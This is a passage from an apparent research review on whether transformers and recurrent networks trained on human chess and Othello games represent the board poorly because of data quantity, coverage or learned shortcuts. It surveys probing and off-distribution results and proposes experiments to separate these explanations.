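If predictable play weakens the board representation, training on the same human games without rewarding the network for predicting the players' preferences should help. Balogh and Jelasity's legal-set objective does this by rewarding the network at each step for treating all legal moves as equally likely, regardless of how good they are or which one the human played.

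The objective did change what the networks predicted. On Lichess games, perplexity on the moves actually played rose from 2.16 to 5.92 per token, so the second model had largely stopped favouring the moves that people like. The board hardly became easier to read:

| Training games | Squares read correctly, next-move, % | Squares read correctly, legal-set, % | Illegal moves, next-move, % | Illegal moves, legal-set, % |
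|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 human (Millionbase) | 90.1 | 88.5 | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 97.0 | 97.3 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8 million by chess programs (Stockfish) | 96.4 | 95.8 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 82.4 | 3.66 | 4.61 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 87.5 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 94.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On Lichess the gain is about one extra correct square in every five positions, while on Millionbase the probe reads about one fewer square correctly in each position. Both scores could have been higher, since adding a joint probe to next-move training raised them to 100.0% on Lichess and 98.8% on Millionbase. An 86-million-parameter network can evidently hold the whole board in a form that a linear probe can read, but having to identify all the legal moves did not lead it to do so.

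This is hard to reconcile with a strong shortcut account of chess, in which the board representation is incomplete mainly because human moves are predictable. It also counts against low action coverage as the main reason, because the legal-set objective shows the network every legal move in every training position. The experiment does not test low state coverage, because the positions stayed the same.

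Random play already rewards a network for knowing every legal move, so changing the objective should make little difference there. Yet the probe's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points on the three random datasets. The new objective itself seems to make the board harder to read, which could hide a benefit on human games. If this side effect were as large on Lichess as on the 10 million random games, the real benefit for Lichess would be about 1.8 points instead of 0.3. The same adjustment for Millionbase, using the 500,000 random games, gives only 0.1 points. Both adjustments assume that the side effect is the same for human and random games, which nobody has checked, but a moderate shortcut effect in the Lichess model remains possible.

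A likely reason for the side effect is where Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes. The probes read the last layer at the end of a move, just before the network predicts the next starting square. A random player picks a piece with ten available moves ten times as often as a piece with one, so predicting that player's starting square requires some information about how many moves each piece has. The legal-set objective gives both pieces the same probability, so at that point the network only needs to distinguish pieces that can move from pieces that can't. The last layer could therefore have lost much of the information about what each piece is. Probes on the middle layers, where Karvonen's edits to a chess network worked best, might have given a different result.

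The legal-set objective also provides richer supervision, because each example lists every legal move instead of just one. An improvement could therefore come from the extra information about the rules rather than from removing an incentive to take shortcuts. This strengthens the negative result for the probe scores, which barely improved even with richer supervision, but it makes the fall in illegal moves harder to interpret. On Lichess, the share of illegal moves dropped from 0.15% to 0.02%, which is a small change in the legal-move rate but removes about seven in eight errors. The objective reduced illegal moves on all three non-random datasets and on none of the random ones, as expected if human preferences had interfered with legality. But the networks could also have become better at applying the rules to a board that they represented no better than before.

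Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves each model gave at least 1% probability with the legal moves. Among models trained to predict the next move, those trained on random games matched the legal moves more closely than those trained on human games. The legal-set objective reduced the mismatch throughout the game. Changing the objective can thus bring a model's predictions closer to the legal moves without much changing how well the board can be read from the model. Similarly, Emami and colleagues' planners trained on optimal plans ranked valid actions badly, although probes could detect which actions were valid.

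The legal-set models look worse when attacked by an opponent. An opponent that moved at random provoked an error in 91% of games against the legal-set Lichess model, compared with 11% against the next-move model. Most of that difference probably comes from game length. The next-move model plays sensible chess, and its games lasted about 50 moves on average after the opening. The legal-set model doesn't favour good moves, so its games lasted about 132. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many models, especially legal-set models trained on large datasets, broke down abruptly beyond that length.

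Legal-set training also had uneven results on recognising the end of a game. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a model signalled the end immediately after checkmate or stalemate and not before. Legal-set training raised the success rate from 31% to 61% on Lichess but lowered it from 3.9% to zero on Millionbase. In 94% of Millionbase games the players stop before the rules end the game, usually because someone resigns, so a model trained on them has few examples of checkmate or stalemate. Recognising checkmate requires both the board state and the rules, so a legal-set model that never recognises it has not learned everything the objective was meant to teach.

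The chess result is at best suggestive for Othello. A chess board is fairly easy to follow from the moves, so a network would save little computation by not tracking it. A shortcut that avoids tracking Othello's flips would save much more. No one appears to have trained a network on championship Othello games to predict the set of legal moves.

### Local rules in models trained on random games

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that even a model trained on random games seems to work largely by heuristics. Their best guess was that it computes the board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, though they could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm. The shortcut account is therefore not a claim that human-trained networks use rough heuristics while random-trained networks run a proper algorithm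 for updating the board.

They traced one such rule to a neuron in the second layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent of whoever moves next". A neuron in the first layer blocks the rule if B4 is empty. The rule sometimes fires by mistake because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them. Later layers correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, so the network needs separate rules for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

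The network appears to find legal moves in a similar way. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of enemy discs next to it and one of the player's own discs at the far end. They found 610 neurons that are active almost exactly when one of a small group of patterns that make the same move legal is present, with F1 scores above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. Lin and colleagues suspect that these help because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game and often legal late.

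One reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explained that a neater method may not be available because a module that worked out which discs flip would need to know their current colours. These depend on the module's own earlier answers, which a transformer cannot feed back into the same layer. According to another reply, a collection of heuristics is plausibly close to the best this architecture can do. If so, the heuristics are not a sign that training on random games went wrong.

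Later work supports part of this finding but also limits it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree, which is effectively a short list of if-then rules, to each neuron, using the board, the last move and the latest flips as inputs. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

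Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons linked to one particular pattern and checked whether the network stopped predicting the move that the pattern makes legal. On the 48 playable squares outside the central block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but usually something else keeps the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. One candidate, from work by Maar that they cite, is circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and do not follow simple rules.

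A network can rely on local rules and still represent the board well and use that representation. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) changed the activations along directions found by linear probes, which steered the network's predictions almost perfectly to the legal moves on the edited board. The rules that Lin and colleagues describe largely serve to build that board or to read moves from it, whereas a shortcut, in the account's sense, would let the network avoid tracking part of the board. Nanda contrasted the full board with a set of simple heuristics, but the network that tracks the full board apparently also consists largely of heuristics, though a great many of them.

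A network that learns the board rule by rule needs examples of each rule. Every move in a training game is an example of at least one of the 1,036 patterns. The synthetic model's 1.2 billion moves provide an average of more than a million examples per pattern, while the championship model's 7 million provide about 6,500. Human games also contain few examples of some patterns, because players rarely make the moves those patterns allow. The championship model may have learned fewer of these rules, and the missing ones would then mostly be those for discs that seldom affected the players' moves.

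## What do tests on unfamiliar play reveal about the cause?

A network that tracks the board by applying the rules to each move should work equally well no matter who chose the moves. An off-distribution test checks this by giving a human-trained model legal games unlike those people play, usually with some or all moves chosen at random. If the model passes, its board representation does not depend on the habits of human players, and neither low coverage nor shortcuts can have weakened it much.

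If the model fails, any of the three explanations could still be right. For example, strong Othello players avoid moving early to B2, the square diagonally next to a corner, because it tends to give the corner away, while random players choose it as readily as any other legal move. After such a move, a human-trained model might get the resulting flips wrong and soon make an illegal move. The cause could be poor coverage, with too few early moves to B2 in its training games. It could also be a shortcut, if the model learned cues that predict human moves in normal positions but mislead it here. Too little data could also explain the failure, since a larger collection of tournament games would include more such blunders.

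Failure on random play therefore can't show which account is correct. Researchers can learn more by also changing something else, such as what the network is trained to predict, and checking whether the failure persists.

### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues let the championship and synthetic Othello models play out games, but replaced some of their chosen moves with other legal ones. The replacement was either a random legal move or the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of games that stayed legal throughout:

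| Moves replaced, % | Championship, random replacement | Championship, least likely replacement | Synthetic, random replacement | Synthetic, least likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the championship model "fails immediately" with detours, but its perfect record without them also needs explaining. Li and colleagues found that this model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time on tournament games. At that rate, it would complete a 60-move game without an illegal move only about 4% of the time. It presumably does much better without detours because always playing its own top choice keeps it on the most popular lines, and may even produce the same few games repeatedly.

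A detour may therefore only return the model to its ordinary error rate. Suppose the model makes no illegal moves before the first detour, and 5.17% of the moves it chooses after that are illegal. With 1% of moves replaced, about 67% of games would stay legal, close to the observed 66% and 70%. Rare detours thus seem to harm the model's play no more than following a tournament game does.

The championship model does worse when detours are frequent. With half the moves replaced, the same calculation predicts that 22% of games would stay legal, but at most 1% did. To produce that result, the model would have to choose an illegal move about 15% of the time, three times as often as on tournament games. Random play makes the model worse, but the model was already unreliable on the kind of game it was trained on.

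Random detours make the synthetic model's games more like its training data, so this was hardly an off-distribution test for that model, and its success is less impressive than it looks.

### Random openings in chess

Balogh and Jelasity ran a similar test on their next-move chess model trained on 16 million Lichess games. As before, the model played Black against opponents that make only legal moves. In the original test, each game began with 10 moves copied from a training game. In the new one, it began with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, counting both players' moves. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games in which the model made an error:

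| How the opponent chose its moves | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| To make an illegal reply most likely | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| To confuse the probe's reading of the board | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| The model's least likely legal move | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| The model's most likely legal move | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

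Balogh and Jelasity attribute the low error rates after familiar openings to a "strong gravitation" towards familiar play. A model trained on human games puts most of its probability on a few sensible moves, which steer the game back towards positions like those it learned from. A long random opening makes that return harder. They conclude that the model has not learned the true rules for how the board changes.

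The explanation is plausible and also fits the championship Othello model's perfect record in undisturbed games. But the test doesn't show the steering itself, because it doesn't measure whether positions become more like those in the training games as play continues.

The random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, so the test changes both familiarity and length. Lichess games in the training set average 70 moves, so after a 60-move opening the model makes its first move near the end of a typical game. Some of the rise from 10.7% to 49.5% could come from playing so late in the game. Openings of 60 moves copied from real games would have separated the two effects.

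Balogh and Jelasity count an error when the model makes an illegal move, and also when it signals that the game has ended but it has not. About 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because a player resigns, so the model has learned to predict endings that the rules do not require. After familiar openings, the error rate against the opponent that played the model's most likely move was 28.7%, and false endings accounted for about 21 percentage points of it. This may be why the error rate against that opponent at first fell when the openings became random. The breakdown covers only familiar openings, so false endings may also contribute to the rises in the other rows.

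A second model gives a small clue about the cause. It was trained on the same games, but with a joint probe, so it also learned to output the board. Against the random opponent, the share of games in which it made errors rose from 7.5% after familiar openings to 22.1%, 27.2% and 34.3% after random ones. After 60 random moves, its rate was 15 percentage points lower than that of the model without the joint probe. Coverage cannot explain the difference, because both models saw the same positions and moves. Training a network to track the whole board seems to make it somewhat more reliable on unfamiliar play, as the shortcut account would suggest. However, Balogh and Jelasity report only one model of each kind, and the joint-probe model still made errors in a third of games.

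Failing on unfamiliar openings also doesn't make the Lichess model worse than one trained on random play. Even after 60 random moves, it made errors in 49.5% of games against the random opponent, while the model trained on 10 million random games made errors in 67.3% of games after openings from its own training set. The comparison is loose because the second model's games lasted about 107 moves after the opening, so it had many chances to fail.

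### Worse play or a worse board?

Karvonen also tested his chess networks on random openings, but he measured how often they won. He reports in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that the larger network's win rate against the chess program Stockfish fell from 70% to 17% when each game started with 20 random moves.

A reader of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* suggested that random openings might push any two players towards an even result. Karvonen checked by playing strong settings of Stockfish against weaker ones, with 5,000 games for each comparison. The table shows how often the stronger setting won, in per cent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point:

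| Stockfish settings | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 67.5 |

The stronger program kept nearly all of its advantage, so the cause of the network's collapse lies in the network itself. But the network could lose games without losing track of the board. It learned to predict players of all strengths, and a probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for an untrained network. Twenty random moves look like very weak play. A network that has tracked the board perfectly may then predict more weak moves, because that is what usually follows in its training games.

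Some evidence supports this reading. Karvonen found that adding a direction associated with player skill to the activations multiplied the win rate by up to 2.6. A 70% win rate cannot rise that much, so the increase must have occurred where the network was losing most of its games, as it did after random openings. An edit that only signals stronger play presumably cannot supply a missing board representation. The fall in win rate is therefore weak evidence for any of the three accounts, because those accounts concern the board representation, not the quality of play.

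### Networks that never predict a move

According to the shortcut account, training models to predict the next move causes their weaker board representations. Walker and Lyons instead trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the position after every move. Each output has 75 parts, 64 for the contents of the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. The training penalty covers all 75, so a network cannot improve its score by guessing the player's next move.

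They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network reads moves one at a time and updates a stored summary after each, which suits the task of keeping a board up to date. The table shows how often the largest version of each network, with 35 to 43 million parameters, got all 75 parts right, in per cent. Each test used 10,000 games, and Walker and Lyons cut one set of random games to the lengths of the human ones:

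| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

The transformer got 2.6% of positions wrong on random games of human length, compared with 0.04% on human games. The predictability of human moves can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the network never had to predict them. Narrow coverage can explain it, as can a different kind of shortcut, in which a network infers the contents of a square from what is typical.

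Walker and Lyons write a move as two squares without naming the piece, so "d1h5", to invent an example, could be a queen or a bishop move. In human games it is nearly always the queen, which starts on d1. A network can therefore guess that a queen is on h5 without having tracked what stood on d1. In random games a bishop may have reached d1, and the same guess would be wrong. This shortcut depends on human positions being alike, so it is hard to separate from low state coverage.

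Walker and Lyons rule out two simpler explanations. The random games contain no moves missing from the training data, since the same 1,968 combinations of starting square, destination and promotion occur in both. Memorised positions do not explain the success on human games either. About 23% of the positions in the human test games also occur in the training games, but the largest networks were still right at least 99.93% of the time on the rest. These networks handle new positions very well as long as people produced them. The training data therefore lacks certain kinds of position, which counting the exact positions in it would not reveal.

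We can't assume that this result also holds for the championship Othello model, because the errors here are much smaller. On random games of human length, the largest transformer got 99.96% of individual parts right. With 75 parts per position, that is about one mistake in every 33 positions. The probe on the championship model misreads about six squares per position.

The chess networks are nearly perfect on human games and lose accuracy on random ones, whereas the board is already hard to read from the championship model on tournament games. A network trained on human games can evidently track the board in other human games, at least in chess, with 10 million examples and a direct reward for getting every square right. If narrow coverage explains the 9.4% error in Othello, it must have stopped the model from ever learning a good method of tracking flips. The chess networks show only a milder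 effect, in which a method that works on familiar positions is less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

### The network matters as well as the games

Walker and Lyons trained every network at four sizes on the same games. The gap between human and random games changed greatly with size, as these percentages of fully correct positions show for two of the networks (the random games again have human lengths):

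| Parameters, millions | Transformer, human | Transformer, random | Gated DeltaNet, human | Gated DeltaNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 26.7 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 23.7 |
| About 8 | 74.4 | 39.1 | 99.1 | 88.4 |
| 17–18 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 35–37 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 99.96 | 98.7 |

At about 8 million parameters, the transformer is 35 percentage points less accurate on random games than on human ones, and Gated DeltaNet is 11 points less accurate. At the largest size, both gaps are below 3 points. All the networks learned from the same narrow set of games, so coverage does not set a fixed limit on how well a network handles unfamiliar play. A larger or better-suited network can learn a more general method from those games.

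Gated DeltaNet has a setting that allows stored values to flip sign from one move to the next, without changing the number of parameters. At about 8 million parameters, turning it on raised accuracy on random games of human length from 80.4% to 88.4%, while accuracy on human games rose only from 97.9% to 99.1%. At the largest size, the setting made almost no difference. Walker and Lyons report margins of error that cover variation between test games but not between training runs, so small differences between networks may not be reliable.

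The two Othello models had the same design and size, so these can't explain why one represented the board better. But the results make it risky to judge what a model's training games left out by how badly it fails on random play, since networks trained on the same games can fail to very different degrees.

### Longer games

Random chess games are also much longer than human ones, averaging 328 moves against 69 in the tests by Walker and Lyons. This extra length is why accuracy is much lower on full-length random games than on the shortened ones.

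The low scores partly reflect counting errors. In the full-length games, Gated DeltaNet got all 75 parts right in 61% of positions. It got all 64 squares right in 87%, but both move counters right in only 66%. The four networks got the whole board right in 81% to 92% of positions, a much smaller drop than in the scores for all 75 parts.

Networks also fail at different points in a long game. Between moves 160 and 180, Gated DeltaNet got 87% of positions entirely right and the transformer 80%. Between moves 240 and 260, Gated DeltaNet got 13% right and the transformer 73%. By move 500, none of the networks got any position entirely right. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, including models trained on random play, also broke down beyond the 150-move limit of their training games. Unfamiliar game length can therefore cause failures whether or not the training games came from people.

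Othello games are nearly all the same length, so the championship model's failure after frequent detours must come from the unfamiliar moves and positions.

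## Which experiments would separate the three accounts?

In existing collections of games, the number of games, their coverage and their predictability vary together. To separate the three accounts, researchers have to create games or training targets that vary one of these properties while keeping the others as constant as possible.

Number and coverage are the hardest to separate, but comparing human and random games at equal size is enough to test the quantity account.

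Researchers can measure coverage and predictability before they train the main networks. To measure coverage, they can count the distinct positions after each move and the examples of each of the 1,036 patterns that can make an Othello move legal. To measure predictability, they can train two small networks to predict the next move, one from the true board and one from only the last three moves. The difference in average loss between the two networks measures how much worse the predictions are when they rely only on recent moves. If this difference is no smaller on human games than on random ones, relying on the last three moves cannot explain the gap.

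### Changing the number of games

The simplest experiment is to train the Othello network on 112,000 of the 20 million random games. If only the number of games matters, a probe should misread about 9.4% of squares, as it does in the championship model. If coverage or shortcuts are responsible, the error should be well below 9.4%, because even a small set of random games contains all common kinds of legal move and has no human habits for the network to exploit.

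Yuan and Søgaard have done half of this experiment by counting the illegal moves of models trained on different numbers of random games. They also ran a finer series from 2,000 to 32,000 games, in which models without pretraining improved quickly up to about 12,000 games and more slowly afterwards. Their illegal-move rates suggest that R(112,000) could even be above 9.4%. If so, the difference in dataset size would explain the whole gap between the two original models, although coverage or shortcuts could still limit a model trained on millions of human games.

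Testing that possibility requires more human games than the archives hold. One way to get them is to train an imitator, a network that predicts tournament players' moves, and have it play against itself, sampling each move from its predictions. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) describes an early attempt with GPT-2, which generated more games than the 120,000 in one archive of human play. The temperature setting controlled how varied the moves were. The longest game reached only 43 of 60 moves, but removing illegal moves before sampling could prevent such failures.

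The imitator should take the true board as input instead of the move list. Otherwise its errors in tracking the board would affect its moves, and the network under study would learn from those moves.

An imitator's games will also be as narrow as its source, because it cannot learn openings or habits that never occur in 112,000 games. But it can also make the data too broad. If one in 1,000 of its moves is one no human would play, 20 million games will contain about 1.2 million such moves, which is like mixing in some random play. Researchers could check for both problems by training the imitator on half of the archive and comparing its games with the other half, for example by counting how often games in each set leave known openings. They should also train a network on just 112,000 imitated games. If its probe error is far from the championship model's, the imitation is not close enough.

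Another method uses only real games. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so each human game has four equivalent versions with different move lists. Including all of them would turn 112,000 games into about 450,000. These symmetries are not built into the network, so the added versions serve as new examples, but the players' style and the kinds of position stay the same. A large fall in probe error would therefore favour the quantity account over the coverage account.

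Researchers don't need an imitator to do this in chess, because they can take a subset of any size from the 16 million Lichess games. Balogh and Jelasity compared human and random games at 500,000 games each, and repeating the comparison at 100,000, 2 million and 10 million games would show whether the human and random curves cross.

### Mixing human and random games

A second group of experiments keeps the total number of games fixed and replaces 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the human games with random ones. If the quantity account is right, the proportion of random games makes no difference. The total must be large enough for the purely human and purely random models to differ clearly, so most of the human games would have to come from an imitator.

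If the total is 10 million games, a 1% share of random games contains about 6 million moves, or nearly 5,800 examples per legal-move pattern on average. That should be enough to cover the kinds of move that people avoid, while the network can still learn from the other 9.9 million games how discs flip in ordinary play. So if the coverage account is right, most of the improvement should come from the first few per cent of random games.

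The incentive to track the board grows more gradually. In the earlier example of two boards differing in one disc, confusing them raised the loss by 0.00035 nats when human players almost never chose the extra move, and by 0.036 nats under random play. With 1% random games, the average increase is only about 0.0007 nats, rising to 0.004 with 10% and 0.018 with 50%. If the shortcut account is right, the board should keep getting easier to read as the share of random games increases.

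The two predictions differ in degree, so the shape of the curve alone may not distinguish them. Mixing human and random games also changes coverage and predictability together. No published study appears to have mixed them in Othello or chess, and the closest evidence comes from mixing games with different rules.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same shape as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello and several variants. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. They trained single-game networks on 20 million random games and mixed networks on 20 million from each of two games.

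They scored predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the true probability distribution of the next move, Q is the network's prediction and U gives every possible move the same probability. D(P‖Q) is the average extra penalty for predicting with Q when the moves follow P. A perfect network scores 1, and one no better than uniform guessing scores 0. On ordinary Othello, the single-game network scored 0.995, while the networks that had also learned NoMidFlip or DelFlank scored 0.991 and 0.992. Mixing therefore did little harm to prediction, though the probes read the board somewhat less accurately from the mixed networks.

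The mixed networks also largely shared one board representation across games. When Chawla and colleagues used a probe trained on one game to edit the represented board in the other, the predictions followed the edit almost as well as with a probe trained on the same game. Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip often give the same disc different colours, and the more often this happened on a square, the more the network's representations of that square differed between the games.

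Human and random games have the same rules, so a mixed network could use a single board representation for both. What it learns about flips from random games could then plausibly help it in human games too. However, the *MetaOthello* networks had an extra 20 million games to learn from, whereas mixing at a fixed total reduces the number of human games. Chawla and colleagues also tested only equal mixtures and trained each network once.

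One of their results shows how a mixed network might still track the board poorly in human games. Some move lists are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, but random DelFlank play hardly ever produces long ones. Of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal in ordinary Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On the longer shared lists, a probe read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with 67%. The network had treated the games as ordinary Othello and mostly stopped tracking the DelFlank board. Adding a vector at the second layer to signal DelFlank raised the probe's accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

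A similar edit could help separate the shortcut and coverage accounts. A network trained on both human and random games might detect human play and switch to shortcuts, tracking the full board only when the moves look random. Researchers could give it a human game, add the vector that signals random play, and probe the board again at a later layer. If the probe read the board much more accurately, the result would support the shortcut account, in which the network can track the full board but normally does not in human games. If nothing changed, the test would be inconclusive, because the vector might have failed to switch the network's method.

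### Random openings followed by human-like play

If every game started with ten random moves and an imitator of human play then took over, the main change would be in state coverage. Takizawa counted nearly three million positions after ten moves, and 20 million such games would reach a large share of them. The imitator would still follow human preferences after that, so it would avoid the same kinds of bad move, and its next move would remain fairly predictable.

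This should help a great deal if human-trained models do badly because their training games leave out too many positions, but it should help little if shortcuts are the cause. The quantity account predicts no change, as long as the comparison uses the same number of games from the same imitator.

Researchers should leave the ten random moves out of the training penalty. Otherwise the network would also train on unpredictable moves, and the experiment would become another way of mixing human and random play. They should also leave the first ten moves of the comparison games out of the penalty, so that both networks learn to predict the same number of moves from the same stages of the game.

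The imitator may also play differently after a strange opening. When Karvonen started 4,000 chess games with random moves, a probe for player skill classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. An imitator that takes the move list as input could likewise classify the players as weak and play weaker, more varied moves. An imitator that takes only the current board as input, or that has a fixed skill setting, would avoid part of this problem. It would still have to play humanlike moves in positions that people rarely reach, so researchers should check that its moves stay about as predictable as in normal games.

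### Changing the target but not the position

Researchers can change the incentive to take shortcuts without generating new games. The network trains on the same championship games, but at each point the target is a random legal move instead of the player's move. The input sequence still continues with the player's move. State coverage and the number of games stay the same, while the targets become as unpredictable as random play and include moves that people avoid.

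A random target provides only one move per position, unlike Balogh and Jelasity's legal-set objective, so an improvement could not come from showing the network several legal moves at once. But if researchers draw a new target on every pass through the games, the network gradually sees more of the legal moves. Keeping the same target on every pass would show how much this matters.

Random targets both increase action coverage and reduce predictability, so a gain could support either the coverage or the shortcut account. Another version could separate them by using the player's move as the target 95% of the time and a random legal move the other 5%. Over many passes, the targets would include every common kind of legal move, but predicting them would still mostly require predicting human choices. In a position with ten legal moves, the incentive to learn about an unpopular move would be about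 0.002 nats, compared with 0.036 for fully random targets. A large improvement from the 5% version would support the coverage account, while an improvement that appeared only with fully random targets would support the shortcut account.

Both versions should also run on a large set of imitated games, because 112,000 championship games may be too few for a network to learn how discs flip, whatever the targets are.

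### From random moves to strong ones

An Othello engine, a program that evaluates moves, could produce a whole range of play between random and near-optimal. If *v*(*m*) is the engine's estimate of how many discs move *m* will win by, it can choose moves with probability

*p*(*m*) = exp(*v*(*m*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*v*(*m′*)/*T*)

where the sum covers all legal moves *m′*. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the engine prefers good moves. Suppose one move is four discs better than another. At *T* = 100 the engine chooses it only 1.04 times as often, at *T* = 2 about 7 times as often, and at *T* = 0.5 about 3,000 times as often.

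The quantity account predicts the same probe error at every temperature. Under the other two accounts, the error should rise as the engine becomes more selective at lower temperatures. It should rise mainly when whole kinds of move disappear from the games if the coverage account is right, and whenever the moves become easier to predict from partial information if the shortcut account is right.

An engine that tries to lose could help separate these effects. Reversing the sign of *v* makes the engine choose bad moves as consistently as it chose good ones. A training set split equally between games by winning engines and games by losing engines would cover many more kinds of move than either half alone, but each move would be almost as predictable once the network had recognised the style. If coverage is the problem, the combined set should produce a much better board representation than the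 same number of games between winning engines.

Researchers know the engine's probabilities, so they can also calculate D(P‖Q), the network's excess loss over a perfect predictor. They can't do this for human games, where the true probabilities are unknown. If the network predicts the engine almost perfectly but the board is still hard to read from its activations, that would be strong evidence for a shortcut. If it predicts the engine poorly, and both prediction and board readability improve with more games, a shortage of data is more likely. Researchers should report the excess loss in nats as well as α, because an important difference can be tiny. An excess loss of 0.00035 nats would usually change α only in the fourth decimal place.

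No published study appears to have trained separate Othello or chess networks on games that an engine played at a series of temperatures. The closest chess data are Balogh and Jelasity's games, in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, but these form a single dataset. Outside board games, Vafa et al. and Emami et al. each compared only three kinds of behaviour rather than a graded series.

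Each temperature needs a separate network trained from random weights, because the question in Othello is what a network learns from games of a given strength. Changing the skill setting of a single trained network would not answer that question. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves at a chosen skill level. Probes for chess concepts were almost equally accurate at every level, and retraining only the last layer raised the rate at which the network chose the best move at the lowest level from 14.4% to 82.8%. A network can therefore make weak moves while encoding the same information as when it makes strong ones.

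### Predictions side by side

The table shows what each account predicts for the probe error if that account is the whole explanation. "Gain" means the board becomes easier to read.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | Quantity | Coverage | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut random games to 112,000 | Number, some coverage | Random play | Error rises to about 9.4% | Error stays well below 9.4% | Error stays well below 9.4% |
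| Grow human-like games to 20 million | Number, some coverage | Human style | Error falls to about 1.7% | Error levels off above 1.7% | Error levels off or falls slowly |
| Mix in random games | Coverage, predictability | Total number | No change | Most of the gain from the first few per cent | Gain continues as the random share rises |
| Random openings, human-like continuation | Positions | Number, style after the opening | No change | Gain if positions were missing | Little change |
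| Human positions, random targets | Target moves, predictability | Number, positions | No change | Gain if moves were missing | Gain |
| Human positions, 5% random targets | Target moves | Number, positions, most predictability | No change | Gain if moves were missing | Small gain |
| Engine from uniform to near-optimal | Coverage, predictability | Number | No change | Error rises as kinds of move disappear | Error rises as moves become predictable |

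No single experiment in the table separates all three accounts. Those that change the number of games test the quantity account, and the random openings and the 5% targets best separate coverage from shortcuts.

### Matching the games and the training

Comparing equal numbers of games is fair in Othello. In chess, random games are longer, so researchers should match the number of moves and cut the games to similar lengths. Otherwise the network trained on random games would also see more late positions.

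Matching the amount of training is harder, because a larger dataset gets more weight updates if the number of passes is equal. Chawla and colleagues made 250 passes with 4,096 games per update. That is about 1.2 million updates on 20 million games, but it would be only about 6,800 on 112,000 games. If the number of updates were equal instead, the network would go through the smaller set more than 44,000 times and could memorise the games long before training ended.

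Researchers should compare networks both after equal passes through the data and after equal numbers of updates, because neither comparison is fair on its own. They should also probe the board representation throughout training and record the error on new games, to detect whether the representation improves and then gets worse as the network memorises its training games. If longer training on 112,000 games corrects the weak board representation, the original difference was due more to the number of updates than to a shortage of games.

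Each training length needs its own complete run, because a long run stopped early is not equivalent to a short one. Balogh and Jelasity, like many researchers, changed the size of the updates during training, increasing it over the first 10% of the run and then steadily reducing it. Halfway through a long run, the updates are still large, whereas a complete run of half the length would end with small ones.

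### Measuring the board

Researchers should test every network on the same positions, half from human games and half from random ones, using only games that are not in any training set. They should report the two halves separately, since an average could hide that a network does well only on the kind of play it was trained on. Karvonen trained his probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, so 10,000 games would be a reasonable size for each half.

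The probes should label discs as "mine" or "yours" and cover every layer, because the best layer may differ between networks. Researchers should report errors on discs separately from errors on all squares. They should also compare the results with two baselines. The first uses the same probes on an untrained network. The second guesses that each square holds whatever it most often holds at that move, calculated separately for human and random positions.

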